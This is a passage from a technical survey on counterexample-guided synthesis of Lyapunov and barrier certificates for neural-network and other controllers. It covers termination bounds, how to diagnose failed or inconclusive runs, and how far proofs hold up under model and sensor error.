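Choosing the midpoint also works when most of the interval is invalid. If the first equation is x₁' = −x₁ + 6x₂, only values above 9 are valid. The learner may have to reject 5, 7.5 and 8.75, but each failure removes at least half of the remaining interval and never removes the part from 9 to 10. The learner therefore finds a valid value by its fourth candidate, whichever counterexamples the solver returns.

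### Cutting through the centre

The same argument works with more coefficients if V is linear in them. Each counterexample then removes all candidates on one side of a flat boundary, including the failed one but no valid ones. A cut near the centre of the remaining set removes a substantial share of it, whatever the cut's direction. Cutting-plane methods are based on this fact.

To limit the number of rounds, the proofs assume that the valid coefficients include a ball of some radius ρ, called the robustness radius. V stays valid if the coefficients move less than ρ from the centre of this ball. No counterexample can remove any part of the ball, so the remaining set can never become smaller than the ball. If every failure shrinks the set at a known rate, only a limited number of failures can occur.

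For the two-state system, ρ can be worked out by hand. The quadratic function V = p₁x₁² + 2p₂x₁x₂ + p₃x₂² is valid exactly when

p₁ > 0 and p₁(p₃ − p₁) > p₂²

If all three coefficients must lie between −1 and 1, the largest ball inside this set has a radius of about 0.29. Its centre is V = 0.29x₁² + 0.71x₂².

A cut through the centre of gravity of the remaining set always removes at least 36 per cent of its volume. Computing that point takes too long when there are many coefficients, so practical methods use other centres.

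### The largest ellipsoid

In *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Sriram Sankaranarayanan fit the largest ellipsoid they can into the set of remaining candidates and try its centre next. If that candidate fails, the largest ellipsoid that fits into the smaller set has at most 8/9 of the previous volume.

Suppose there are q coefficients, each between −Δ and Δ. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius Δ. After k failures, the volume has fallen to at most (8/9)ᵏ of its original value, while a ball of radius ρ has (ρ/Δ)^q of that value. The remaining set can no longer hold such a ball once k exceeds

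q ln(Δ/ρ) / ln(9/8)

For three coefficients, Δ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 59 rounds. For the two-state system, where ρ is 0.29, at most 31 candidates can fail. The limit grows slowly as ρ shrinks, because halving ρ adds about six rounds per coefficient.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan apply this method to a harder problem than checking a given controller. They search for a control Lyapunov function V, which must decrease at every state under at least one permitted command. They then derive the controller from V by choosing such a command at each state.

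This freedom breaks the cutting-plane argument. At a counterexample, each possible command gives a different linear condition on the coefficients, and V needs to satisfy only one of them. The remaining set may therefore have gaps or dents, so a cut through its centre no longer has a simple effect.

They restore the argument with a demonstrator, an existing controller that supplies one command for each counterexample. The learner requires V to decrease under that command, which is a single linear condition. The demonstrator does not need to be fast enough to run on the real system or have a proof of its own, because the final controller replaces it. In their tests it was a model predictive controller. Their earlier method, which had no demonstrator, reached a two-hour time limit on every test problem.

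A poor demonstrator can exclude valid functions but cannot cause a false proof, because the verifier still checks the result. In tests on an aircraft-like ducted fan in forward flight, using random demonstrations instead of counterexamples made the conditions unsolvable in every trial. This suggests that no function in the template decreases under all of the demonstrator's commands. The loop still found a control Lyapunov function after four demonstrations, because the function can decrease under other commands.

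A fixed controller, such as the network in the steering study, supplies exactly one command at each state, so it needs no demonstrator. The bound does not cover loops that train the controller together with V, because the constraints then multiply the controller's unknowns by those of V, and a counterexample no longer removes a half-space.

### The analytic centre

In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) propose the analytic centre instead. With this choice, the learner's problem can still include the constraint that the matrix P is positive definite. Their controllers are fixed ReLU networks.

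The stopping proof tracks the sum of ln(1/slack) over all constraints, measured at the analytic centre. If the valid set contains a ball of radius ρ, every suitably scaled constraint has a slack of at least ρ at the ball's centre. The analytic centre minimises this sum, so after k counterexamples the sum is at most about k ln(1/ρ).

Each cut also shrinks the remaining set, which raises the sum. For n state variables, the sum must be at least about (k/2) ln(k/n³). Both estimates can hold only while k is below roughly n³/ρ², so the loop must stop by then. This limit is only an order of magnitude, since it leaves out a constant factor.

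Hsieh and colleagues use a version with explicit constants. It assumes that the coefficients lie in a cube with sides of length 1. With q coefficients, the method must have found a valid candidate or excluded a ball of radius ρ as soon as

ρ²/q ≥ [1/2 + 2q ln(1 + (k + 1)/(8q²))] / (2q + k + 1)

For q = 3 and ρ = 0.1, this takes 8,811 rounds, compared with 59 for the ellipsoid method. The two figures use different scales because the ellipsoid calculation allowed coefficients from −1 to 1, a cube with sides of length 2. The table uses the smaller cube for both methods.

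| Radius ρ | Rounds, largest ellipsoid | Rounds, analytic centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 701 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 8,811 |
| 0.05 | 59 | about 47,300 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 1.84 million |

The ellipsoid bound depends on the logarithm of ρ, while the analytic-centre bound grows a little faster than 1/ρ². The analytic-centre bound is therefore useless in practice when a template has a narrow range of valid coefficients, even if it has only three coefficients.

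### What an iteration limit proves

A loop can use these formulas to set its maximum number of rounds. The user chooses a radius ρ, and the formula gives the number of failures after which no ball of that radius can remain. If the loop reaches that number, the template contains no certificate with that much room around it, though a valid V with less room may still exist.

The conclusion depends on running the full number of rounds. Hsieh and colleagues use the formula to define the limit, but in their experiments they set it to 40. With three coefficients, 40 rounds exclude only solution sets that contain a ball of radius 0.45, and the largest ball that fits in the cube has a radius of 0.5. Such a solution set would fill at least 39 per cent of the cube.

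No quadratic template can meet that requirement. The cube is centred on zero, so each coefficient lies between −0.5 and 0.5. V must be positive at (1, 0), so the coefficient of x₁² must be positive too. All valid functions therefore lie in one half of the cube, which is too narrow to hold a ball with a radius above 0.25. According to the formula, the first 700 rounds rule out nothing.

When it reaches the limit, the algorithm outputs that no robust Lyapunov function exists, but 40 rounds would not justify that conclusion. This does not affect the published proofs. The successful runs on polynomial systems needed at most seven candidates.

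Without a minimum radius, a loop may run forever on an unsuitable template. Suppose the learner for the two-state system must keep c between 0 and 1, although a valid c must exceed 1. If the learner always picks the middle and the solver returns the same kind of counterexample as in the endless run, the candidates are 0.5, 0.875, 0.969 and so on. Each failure shortens the remaining interval to a quarter of its length, but the interval never becomes empty. With a minimum radius of ρ = 0.01, the loop would stop after three failures, because the interval would then be shorter than 0.02.

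Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes valid functions fill a region of coefficient space. If no valid function exists, the loop stops only if its linear conditions happen to become contradictory.

A template can also contain valid functions that don't fill any region. In the whole-plane example from Liu and Fitzsimmons, these functions lie on a single line, which contains no ball. Cutting through the centre brings the candidates closer to that line but doesn't guarantee that any of them will lie on it. Liu and Fitzsimmons remove two coefficients by algebra, which turns the line into an interval, so the bounds apply again.

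### Bounds and actual runs

Both formulas assume that the solver returns the least helpful counterexamples, and actual runs are much shorter. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan compared three centres on eight problems: the centre of the largest ellipsoid, the analytic centre, and the centre of the largest ball that fits into the remaining set. A linear program can find the ball's centre quickly, but this choice comes with no guaranteed reduction in volume. The table gives the number of rounds. In the last column, the verifier looked for the worst violation instead of accepting any counterexample.

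| Problem | Largest ball | Analytic centre | Largest ellipsoid | Largest ellipsoid, worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first segment | 81 | 85 | 71 | 36 |
| Unicycle, second segment | 83 | 76 | 57 | 15 |
| Cart with rotating arm | 185 | 95 | 76 | 36 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 163 | 57 | 50 | 35 |
| Bicycle | 99 | 31 | 25 | 15 |
| Two bicycles | 759 | 96 | 81 | 66 |
| Ducted fan, forward flight | 676 | 113 | 64 | 16 |
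| Ducted fan, hovering | 499 | 146 | 116 | 75 |

The coefficients could range from −100 to 100, and the ellipsoid method stopped at ρ = 0.001. For the hovering fan, whose quadratic V has 21 coefficients, the formula gives a limit of 2,053 rounds, and the run took 116.

The analytic centre needed 14 to 77 per cent more rounds than the ellipsoid, a much smaller gap than the two or more orders of magnitude between their worst-case bounds. The largest ball did much worse on several problems, especially the two bicycles and the forward flight. This ball touches only the closest constraints, so its centre can sit at one end of a long, thin set, and the next cut may leave most of the set in place.

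Looking for the worst violation reduced the number of rounds on every problem, but with the ellipsoid method it also increased the total time on all of them. For the two bicycles, rounds fell from 81 to 66 while the time rose from 46 to 133 minutes. The bounds limit the number of rounds, and a round can take seconds or hours.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also tested the loop without counterexamples. They drew random states and demonstrations in batches and passed each resulting candidate to the verifier. The single bicycle was the only one of the eight problems on which every trial succeeded. On the two bicycles and the hovering fan, every trial reached the two-hour limit with candidates still left. A random sample may be consistent with the candidate that has just failed, so it may not eliminate any candidates.

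The runs of Chen and colleagues were also short. For one plant with two state variables and a controller with three layers of ten ReLU neurons, the loop found a quadratic V after 10 rounds and 9.8 seconds of solver time. The larger template that also includes the next state needed only 5 rounds, but they took 51 seconds because the verifier had to analyse the network over two steps. The larger template could use the whole region in which the original controller works as its domain, whereas the quadratic template succeeded only after the researchers scaled that region down to 89 per cent.

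### Verifiers that reject valid candidates

The stopping proofs assume that the verifier accepts every valid candidate and returns a true violation for every invalid one. The mixed-integer verifier of Chen and colleagues nearly meets this assumption. It does not check a small box around the target, but the closed loop is linear there, so a separate calculation can prove that the system converges inside the box.

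The termination argument fails if the solver's tolerance produces false counterexamples, because these might not rule out the current candidate or any fixed share of the remaining candidates. Requiring the learner to satisfy its constraints by a margin larger than the tolerance prevents this.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan faced a similar difficulty because dReal was too slow for most of their problems. They used a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces products such as x₁² and x₁x₂ with new variables and keeps only some of the relationships between them. This turns the check into a convex optimisation problem, but the solver can return values for the new variables that match no actual state, and a valid V may fail at such a point.

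Their learner accepts these artificial counterexamples. The condition on V stays linear in the coefficients when the new variables replace the products, so each counterexample removes the candidate that produced it and the ellipsoid bound still holds. However, a cut may also remove valid functions. If the loop ends without a proof, it shows only that no choice of coefficients gives a V that would pass this relaxed check with a robustness radius of ρ.

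A higher degree of relaxation tracks more products and rejects fewer valid functions. On all eight problems, the loop ended without a certificate at the lowest degree tested but found one at a higher degree with the same template and demonstrator, so stopping without a certificate does not show that the template was at fault. For the cart with a rotating arm, the loop failed after 118 rounds at the lower degree and succeeded after 76 at the higher one.

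### Piecewise linear candidates

The bounds also require the valid coefficients to form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two valid choices is also valid. Piecewise linear functions with a fixed number of pieces violate this condition. Let V be the largest of m linear functions, and suppose that V fails at a state where the third one is largest. A better candidate could make the third function decrease there or make another function larger there. Each option allows a convex set of coefficients, but the union of these sets is generally not convex.

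In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Guillaume Berger and Sriram Sankaranarayanan prove that the underlying problem is NP-hard even for two pieces. They consider systems that switch between linear equations in different parts of the state space. The proof translates a known hard problem from logic into such a system. The task in that problem is to assign true or false to each of several statements so that every listed group of three statements or negations contains at least one that is true and at least one that is false.

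The system has one state variable for each statement in the logic problem. V is the larger of two linear functions and must be positive in both directions along each axis, so the two functions need coefficients with opposite signs for each variable. The sign represents true or false. For each group of three statements, the system has a rule of motion under which V can decrease only if the three truth values are not all the same. A fast method for finding V would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly.

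The tree search, which gives each option its own branch, can run forever in its basic form because the learner can keep choosing candidates close to the edge of a branch. The repaired version proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in each branch, and it abandons a branch that no longer has room for a ball of radius ρ. Every path through the tree is then finite, so the algorithm always stops.

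The number of paths can still be very large. With four pieces, two state variables, coefficients between −1 and 1, and ρ = 0.1, the bound allows paths of 137 steps, so the tree could have about 10⁸³ nodes. Actual searches can be far smaller. For a two-state system that rotates as it settles, the algorithm found a function with eight pieces in about a minute. That run used the centre of the largest ball, which is faster to compute but has a weaker guarantee.

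Berger and Sankaranarayanan's other method uses no tree and gives each sampled state its own linear piece. Every counterexample therefore adds coefficients, so there is no fixed set whose volume could shrink. Instead, the proof that the loop stops relies on the learner having to find a function that decreases by a specified margin, while the verifier checks only that the function decreases. The margin of 0.01 ended the run on the two-state system in much the same way.

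The user also limits how stretched V may be, measured as the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from the target to the boundary of a level set of V. A run ends with either a valid function or a proof that no piecewise linear Lyapunov function, with any number of pieces, meets the chosen limits. Every valid function of this type meets some set of limits, so the user can relax the limits and try again. In tests with two to nine state variables, the loop stopped before reaching its theoretical bound.

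## What can be concluded when the loop ends without a proof

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* points out that a failed search does not show whether the system has the property. But an inconclusive run may still prove something about the template, and the remaining constraints often indicate why the search failed.

### When the linear program has no solution

Every certificate of the required kind satisfies all the constraints, so if the constraints contradict one another, the template contains no such certificate. The template may still contain a barrier certificate if the constraints are stricter than a barrier certificate requires, as they are in the steering study by Tuncali and colleagues.

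A margin weakens the conclusion further, since a valid function may fail to meet the margin within the limits on the coefficients. To check whether the margin caused the failure, the engineer can maximise the margin γ, as Kapinski and Deshmukh do. A positive maximum means the original margin was too strict. If the maximum is zero, no function in the template is both positive and decreasing at all the sampled states, because any such function could be scaled to fit the limits and would then have a positive margin.

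Numerical errors can look like either result. A simulator with too long a time step may produce a trace that moves the wrong way. For x' = −x, the simplest integration rule multiplies x by 1 − h at each step, where h is the time step, so with h = 2.5 the simulated state grows in magnitude while the true one shrinks. Such an error cannot cause a false proof, but it can make the linear program infeasible. The optimiser can also return a wrong answer without any simulation error, as it did for Ahmed and colleagues when it reported no solution for a template that contained a valid V.

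### Finding the traces in conflict

An optimiser that reports infeasibility can usually supply a short proof. Write the constraints as Ap ≥ b, where p is the list of unknown coefficients and each row of A comes from one constraint. Farkas's lemma states that this system has no solution exactly when there is a list of non-negative weights y, called Farkas multipliers, with

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb > 0

Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results then gives 0 ≥ yᵀb, which is false.

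Only constraints with a nonzero weight contribute to the contradiction. With q coefficients, q + 1 constraints are always enough, so for a quadratic V in two variables the conflict involves at most four constraints, even if the program contains thousands. The engineer can look up which traces they came from.

The multipliers also allow a check on the optimiser. Suppose that rounding errors leave yᵀA equal to a list of small numbers r instead of zero, and that every coefficient must lie between −Δ and Δ. The contradiction still holds if

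yᵀb > Δ(|r₁| + … + |r_q|)

because the right side is the most that yᵀAp can be. This takes a few multiplications, which a program can carry out in exact fractions.

For example, take the plant x' = −x + u with the controller u = 2 tanh(x). The initial states are |x| ≤ 1 and the unsafe states |x| ≥ 4. With the template V = px² and the condition V' ≤ −γx², two samples are enough for a contradiction:

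- x = 2.5 requires 2.634p ≥ 6.25γ.
- x = 1.5 requires −0.931p ≥ 2.25γ.

With multipliers of 0.931 for the first constraint and 2.634 for the second, the weighted sum is 0 ≥ 11.7γ, which is false for every positive margin γ. Longer simulations from the two states show why the constraints conflict. One trace moves inwards and the other outwards, and both settle at x ≈ 1.915.

### States where no function can decrease

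The controller has created an extra equilibrium there, a state at which f(x) = 0. The Lie derivative at such a state is

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · 0 = 0

for every differentiable V. No template contains a function that strictly decreases throughout a domain with an extra equilibrium in it. Raising the degree can hide the problem, because a more flexible V may have a dip near 1.915 and satisfy both samples. The linear program then has a solution again, but the solver keeps returning states at or near the equilibrium.

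The system in the example is nevertheless safe. B(x) = x² − 9 is at most −8 on the initial states and at least 7 on the unsafe ones, and its Lie derivative at x = ±3 is about −6.1. The decrease query of Tuncali and colleagues would reject V = x² because the query covers all states with 1 < |x| < 4. V passes if the query covers only 2 ≤ |x| < 4. No equilibrium can lie on the barrier's boundary, but any number can lie inside it.

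A safe system can lack a barrier certificate of this form. If x' = 0 everywhere, no state ever moves, so no initial state becomes unsafe, but B' is zero at every state and the strict barrier condition always fails. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* states that every safe system has such a certificate, but this requires an extra assumption.

Periodic orbits also rule out a V that always decreases, because V must return to its old value when the state returns to where it started. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* leaves out certificates for convergence to such orbits because synthesizing them automatically proved impractical without knowing where the orbit lies. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (2026) surveys the general theory. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of occasional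 jumps, no matter how small the jumps are required to be. Charles Conley proved that there is always a function that strictly decreases along traces outside the chain recurrent set and stays constant on each trace inside it.

Learned controllers often miss their target slightly. In *Learning the optimal state-feedback via supervised imitation learning* (2019), networks that imitated an optimal controller brought the system to rest away from the target. On both control tasks, the system came to rest furthest from the target under the least accurate network. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning and proposes giving the network the accumulated error as an extra input, so that the system can come to rest only at the goal. Yet many tools assume that the target is the only equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues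 assume this for Hyperlyve, and *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* builds it into the definition of a Lyapunov function.

An engineer can test this assumption before starting the loop. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) uses a root-finding algorithm to locate an equilibrium near the target, then checks the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f at that point. If all of them have negative real parts, nearby traces settle there. An SMT solver can also prove that f(x) = 0 has no solution in the rest of the domain.

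For the steered car, the test only requires plotting k(d, 0) against d. The car is at an equilibrium when sin θ = 0 and u = 0, and within the domain sin θ = 0 only when θ = 0. The extra equilibria are therefore the values of d at which k(d, 0) = 0, however many neurons the controller has. For example, the controller u = tanh(5d + 7θ + 10) would hold the car parallel to the path at d = −2. This state lies outside the initial set, so no V could pass the decrease query.

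How to handle an extra equilibrium depends on its type and on the property to be proved. If nearby traces settle there, the claim that every state in the domain converges to the target is false, and the controller has to change. If the equilibrium is unstable, like those at ±2.985 in the one-neuron system, shrinking the domain may exclude it. To prove safety, it is enough to exclude the equilibrium from the decrease query, provided that a barrier's boundary still fits around it.

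### A stable system with no polynomial certificate

The template can also be at fault when the controller is sound. In 2011, Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo published the example

x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂

Every trace of this system converges to zero. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the Lyapunov function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂². With w = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which lies between 0 and 1, its Lie derivative is

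V' = −2(w − wx₂ + x₂²)

The bracket is positive everywhere except at the target, because its discriminant as a quadratic in x₂ is w² − 4w, which is negative when 0 < w < 1. When w = 0, the bracket is x₂².

No polynomial of any degree can replace the logarithm on the whole plane. Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), proves this by comparing a candidate's values at two states. The equations have the exact solution

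x₁(t) = x₁(0) exp(x₂(0)(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − t)

x₂(t) = x₂(0)e⁻ᵗ

A trace that starts at (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) at time ln k. From (10, 10), for example, it reaches about (8,103, 1) before it turns back towards zero. A Lyapunov function would need

V(eᵏ⁻¹, 1) < V(k, k)

for every k above 1. If V is a polynomial, the right side grows no faster than a power of k, while the left side grows exponentially, so the inequality fails for large k. The exception is a V that doesn't depend on x₁ when x₂ = 1. In that case, starting from (k, αk) with another suitable α leads to the same contradiction. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* extends the result to ratios of polynomials.

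Raising the degree after each failure will therefore never produce a proof for the whole plane. On a bounded domain, however, degree two is enough. If |x₁| is at most R, the function V = x₁² + cx₂² decreases everywhere except at the target for every c > R²/4. The coefficient c must exceed 25 when R = 10 and 2,500 when R = 100.

Yarbrough and colleagues ran Fossil on the larger domain with one layer of six squaring neurons, which can represent V = x₁² + 3,000x₂². The template therefore contained a certificate for that domain, but Fossil did not find and prove it in time.

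The margin can cause a similar failure in a linear program. Suppose the template is a general quadratic V = p₁x₁² + 2p₂x₁x₂ + p₃x₂², no coefficient may exceed 1, and the learner requires V' ≤ −γ|x|². The cross term contributes nothing to V' at x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 2, so two states and one limit give

- 2p₁ ≥ γ from the state (1, 0),
- 8p₃ − 20,000p₁ ≥ 10,004γ from the state (100, 2),
- p₃ ≤ 1 from the limit.

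Adding the second constraint, 10,000 times the first and 8 times the limit gives 0 ≥ 20,004γ − 8, so the program is infeasible for any margin above 0.0004. With γ = 0.01, it has no solution on this domain, although V = 0.01x₁² + x₂² meets that margin when both variables range from −10 to 10.

The limit on p₃ has a nonzero multiplier here, so a smaller margin could resolve the conflict. In the earlier example, only constraints from sampled states had nonzero multipliers, so no positive margin would have helped.

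Widening the domain also helps little with V = x₁² + cx₂². A level set that fits inside |x₁| ≤ R has size ℓ ≤ R², so its states satisfy x₂² ≤ R²/c, which is less than 4. The proof therefore covers only starting states with |x₂| < 2, however large R is. To certify starting states with |x₂| ≥ 2, the engineer needs another kind of function or a polynomial of higher degree.

*Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (Peet, 2007) gives a reason to try a higher degree. If f is smooth enough and the system converges exponentially fast on a bounded region, some polynomial Lyapunov function proves that convergence there. But the engineer cannot know when to stop raising the degree, because the required degree cannot be bounded using only the number of state variables and the degree of f. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) recall this earlier result in *A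 Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*.

Their own example shows what can happen when convergence is slower than exponential. In terms of the distance r from the target and the direction φ, it is

r' = r³(5 cos 2φ − 1), φ' = r²

The state spirals around the target. Twice in each turn its distance from the target grows by a factor of about 34, but over the whole turn it shrinks by a factor of about 535. The system is stable, and r² exp(−5 sin 2φ) is a Lyapunov function. But Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the target. A version of the proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

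For this system, raising the polynomial's degree or shrinking the domain does not help as long as the query includes every state near the target. If the engineer excludes a small ball around the target and accepts the weaker guarantee, some polynomial passes, because polynomials can approximate the valid function and its gradient as closely as needed on the rest of a bounded domain.

### Timeouts and exhausted budgets

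A timeout means the solver has neither found a violation nor ruled one out. In the robot-arm tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, Vibecheck timed out on both the valid candidate and the one with a single violation, so a timeout did not indicate whether a candidate was valid. A loop that discards a candidate after a timeout may therefore lose a valid certificate.

Reaching the limit on rounds usually reveals almost as little, because except in the few methods with a proven iteration bound, the limit only reflects how long the user is willing to wait. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* allows 25 rounds, or 100 for certificates that consist of two functions, and counts any run that reaches the limit as a failure. By this measure, 15 of the 250 runs in its main experiments failed. Five of these failures were on the region-of-attraction problem with the lowest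 success rate, where the only Lyapunov functions for the whole plane are non-polynomial and the initial set has separate parts.

Two comparisons in the same paper show how much the chance of finding a proof depends on the learner. The first is between controllers trained with and without the loss term that rewards motion towards the target. The second is between the first and second versions of Fossil, run on the same systems with the same network sizes. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with a proof.

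| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six problems with controllers, loss term added | 80 | 97 |
| Stability of a polynomial system, new version | 90 | 100 |
| Safety, barrier with one linear layer, new version | 40 | 100 |
| Safety, barrier with two sigmoid layers, new version | 50 | 100 |

On the two safety problems, the old version failed in at least half of its runs, while the new version found a barrier in every run using the same kind of network. So neither the system nor the template can have caused the old version's failures. Stalled training or an unlucky starting point can use up a run's budget even when a certificate could be found.

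A tool can fail to find a proof for a stable system. In the tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, Fossil reached the one-hour limit on six of 13 systems, and Hyperlyve proved all six stable. On the epidemic models with six and seven state variables, four out of five Fossil runs succeeded, and the published times average only the successful runs.

Neither Chang and colleagues nor Tuncali and colleagues give a success rate. Tuncali and colleagues report averages over 360 runs, but they do not state how many, if any, ended at one of the three inconclusive exits. Without these counts, an engineer whose own run fails cannot judge whether that is unusual.

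### A diagnostic order

An inconclusive run can have four main causes: the controller is unsafe or unstable, the template is too weak, the domain is too large, or the solver is too slow. No quick test separates them in every case. Liu and Fitzsimmons note that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard even for simple cubic polynomial systems. The steps below start with tests that take little computation and change the controller only after there is evidence that it is unsafe or unstable.

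1. **Simulate from the conflicting states.** These are the states with nonzero Farkas multipliers and the counterexamples that keep returning to the same place. The runs should be long, with a shorter time step than before. If a conflict disappears with the shorter step, simulation error caused it. If the traces settle away from the target or repeat themselves, no V can decrease along them forever, and a root search can confirm an extra equilibrium.

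2. **Search for a real failure.** For safety, a falsifier should look for a trace that runs from an initial state to an unsafe one. A counterexample to the decrease condition is not such a trace, because the system may never reach that state from the initial set. For stability, one trace in the claimed region that settles elsewhere or diverges is enough. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) ran 100 simulations per controller from the edge of the training data, where the networks were likely to be least accurate. Some networks that imitated the optimal controller very accurately still failed to stabilise the system consistently. If the search finds a failure, the controller has to change and the remaining tests are unnecessary.

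3. **Change the margin.** Maximising γ takes one more linear program. If the maximum is positive but small, the engineer can lower the margin or widen the limits on the coefficients. A value close to the optimiser's own tolerance settles nothing until an exact calculation confirms it.

4. **Change the template.** This is the right step if the maximum γ is zero and the earlier simulations revealed no extra equilibrium or periodic orbit. If a V decreases but has no level set of the right size, only that V has failed, and adding the separation conditions to the search may be enough.

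5. **Change the domain.** A smaller domain can exclude an unstable equilibrium and shorten the solver's work. For stability, the proof then covers fewer starting states. For safety, the query has to cover only a region that contains the barrier's boundary, so the initial and unsafe sets can stay the same.

6. **Change the controller.** Retraining is a last resort if no failure has come to light, since it can alter a controller that was safe all along. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, automate this step. When the search yields no valid barrier for a trained controller, they turn the failed barrier into a penalty in the reward and train again. Their method first encloses the network in a polynomial approximation and then uses a sum-of-squares check, so a failure may come from either of these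 steps instead of the controller.

After a timeout, the engineer should at first keep the candidate, search it for violations with a local optimiser, and either give it to a second verifier or split the domain into parts. If most parts pass quickly, the engineer should simulate from the few that do not.

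## What a completed proof establishes

When all the final queries return "unsat", the loop has proved a theorem about the equations in those queries. If x' = f(x) holds exactly, a barrier certificate rules out every unsafe trace from the initial set. A Lyapunov function guarantees convergence from the certified level set, though only to a neighbourhood of the target if the query excluded a ball around it.

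This theorem does not depend on the simulations, so it holds even if they contained errors. If a bug made the simulator compute x' = −x instead of the one-neuron system's true equation, x' = x − 3 tanh(x), the solver would still accept B = x² − 6.25 and reject B = x² − 9, because its queries contain the true equation.

This protection does not apply when the verifier uses samples of f instead of its formula. In the loop of Hsieh and colleagues, the verifier calculates its bounds from simulated values of f, so a wrong value can produce a false proof, as can an underestimated Lipschitz bound. Claims that rest only on simulation, such as a falsifier's failure to find a violation, also depend on the simulator's accuracy.

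An error in the formula given to the solver is more serious, because no later step would catch it. If an engineer exports the weights from the wrong training run, "unsat" is correct for those weights but doesn't show that the deployed controller is safe. Tuncali and colleagues explicitly assume that the deployed system has the same dynamics, weights and activation functions as the dReal queries.

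### How model error uses up the decrease

No plant matches its equations exactly. Suppose the real system obeys x' = f(x) + e, where the error e may change over time but its length never exceeds ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

∇B(x) · (f(x) + e) ≤ ∇B(x) · f(x) + |∇B(x)|ε

If the right side is negative wherever B = 0, B still proves safety. An engineer can add this stricter condition to the solver's query.

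For the one-neuron system with B = x² − 6.25, the boundary is at x = ±2.5. The Lie derivative there is −2.3 and the gradient has length 5. If ε is 0.4, model error reduces the verified decrease by 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, from 2.3 to 0.3, and at ε = 0.46 it reduces the decrease to zero.

A different level set can tolerate larger errors. B = x² − 4 also separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and it tolerates errors up to 0.89 because the controller pushes the state inwards faster at its boundary, x = ±2. When several values of ℓ work, it makes sense to choose the one that tolerates the largest error.

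If the plant differs from its model by more than the tolerance, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. For example, if the plant is x' = 1.2x + u, the state moves outwards at x = 2.5, so the first barrier fails, but the second still holds. If the plant is x' = 1.5x + u, a trajectory starting at x = 2 diverges.

Controller error disrupts convergence more easily than safety. A constant error of 0.1 leaves both barriers valid, but the state settles at about 0.05 instead of zero. V = x² has no margin of decrease at the target, so even a tiny persistent error shifts the resting point. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) finds that a bounded controller error leaves a system only approximately safe and stable. Exact safety requires a margin of decrease at the boundary.

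### Sensors and actuators

The steered car has such a reserve. Its certificate, B = d² + 2dθ + 1.8θ² − 1.7, is for the single-neuron controller u = tanh(5d + 7θ) at a speed of 1. An error in the turn rate changes the Lie derivative of B by at most |2d + 3.6θ| times the error. At every boundary state, B still decreases with an error of 0.5.

This also covers modest sensor errors. If the distance reading is wrong by up to 0.05 and the angle reading by up to 0.03 radians, the input to tanh changes by at most 5 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.03 = 0.46. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the command also changes by at most 0.46.

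The model assumes that the car turns at the commanded rate immediately. If the command swings from one extreme to the other and the wheels take time to follow, the modeled turn rate can be wrong by almost 2. The proof would no longer hold if this were treated as a bounded error, so the engineer should add the actual turn rate to the model as a third state variable.

Some safety proofs leave no margin for error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot at distance p from an obstacle that chooses a new speed v every T seconds and can only drive forwards. The rule p − Tv ≥ 0 is provably safe in exact arithmetic. But when the robot is touching the obstacle, the only safe speed is zero, and any forward error in speed causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can keep pushing the robot forwards. The solution is to let the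 robot reverse and require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest speed error.

Teuber and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier safety proof for adaptive cruise control, which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They revised the control rule and proved a neural controller safe for acceleration errors up to 1.0. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes without errors. A second tool then generated fixed-point code for the network with a rounding error within that bound. Their proofs use a logic for hybrid systems instead of barrier certificates, but the same approach would suit a barrier if the certificate were proved for errors up to a bound and the code's rounding error stayed within it.

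An engineer can also set this bound before training. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to imitate a model predictive controller. They design the original controller to withstand a bounded input disturbance and treat the network's approximation error as that disturbance, so the network inherits the controller's guarantees.

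### Commands that act at intervals

A digital controller computes a command and holds it for a period T before computing the next one. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the usual barrier condition assumes the controller updates its command continuously.

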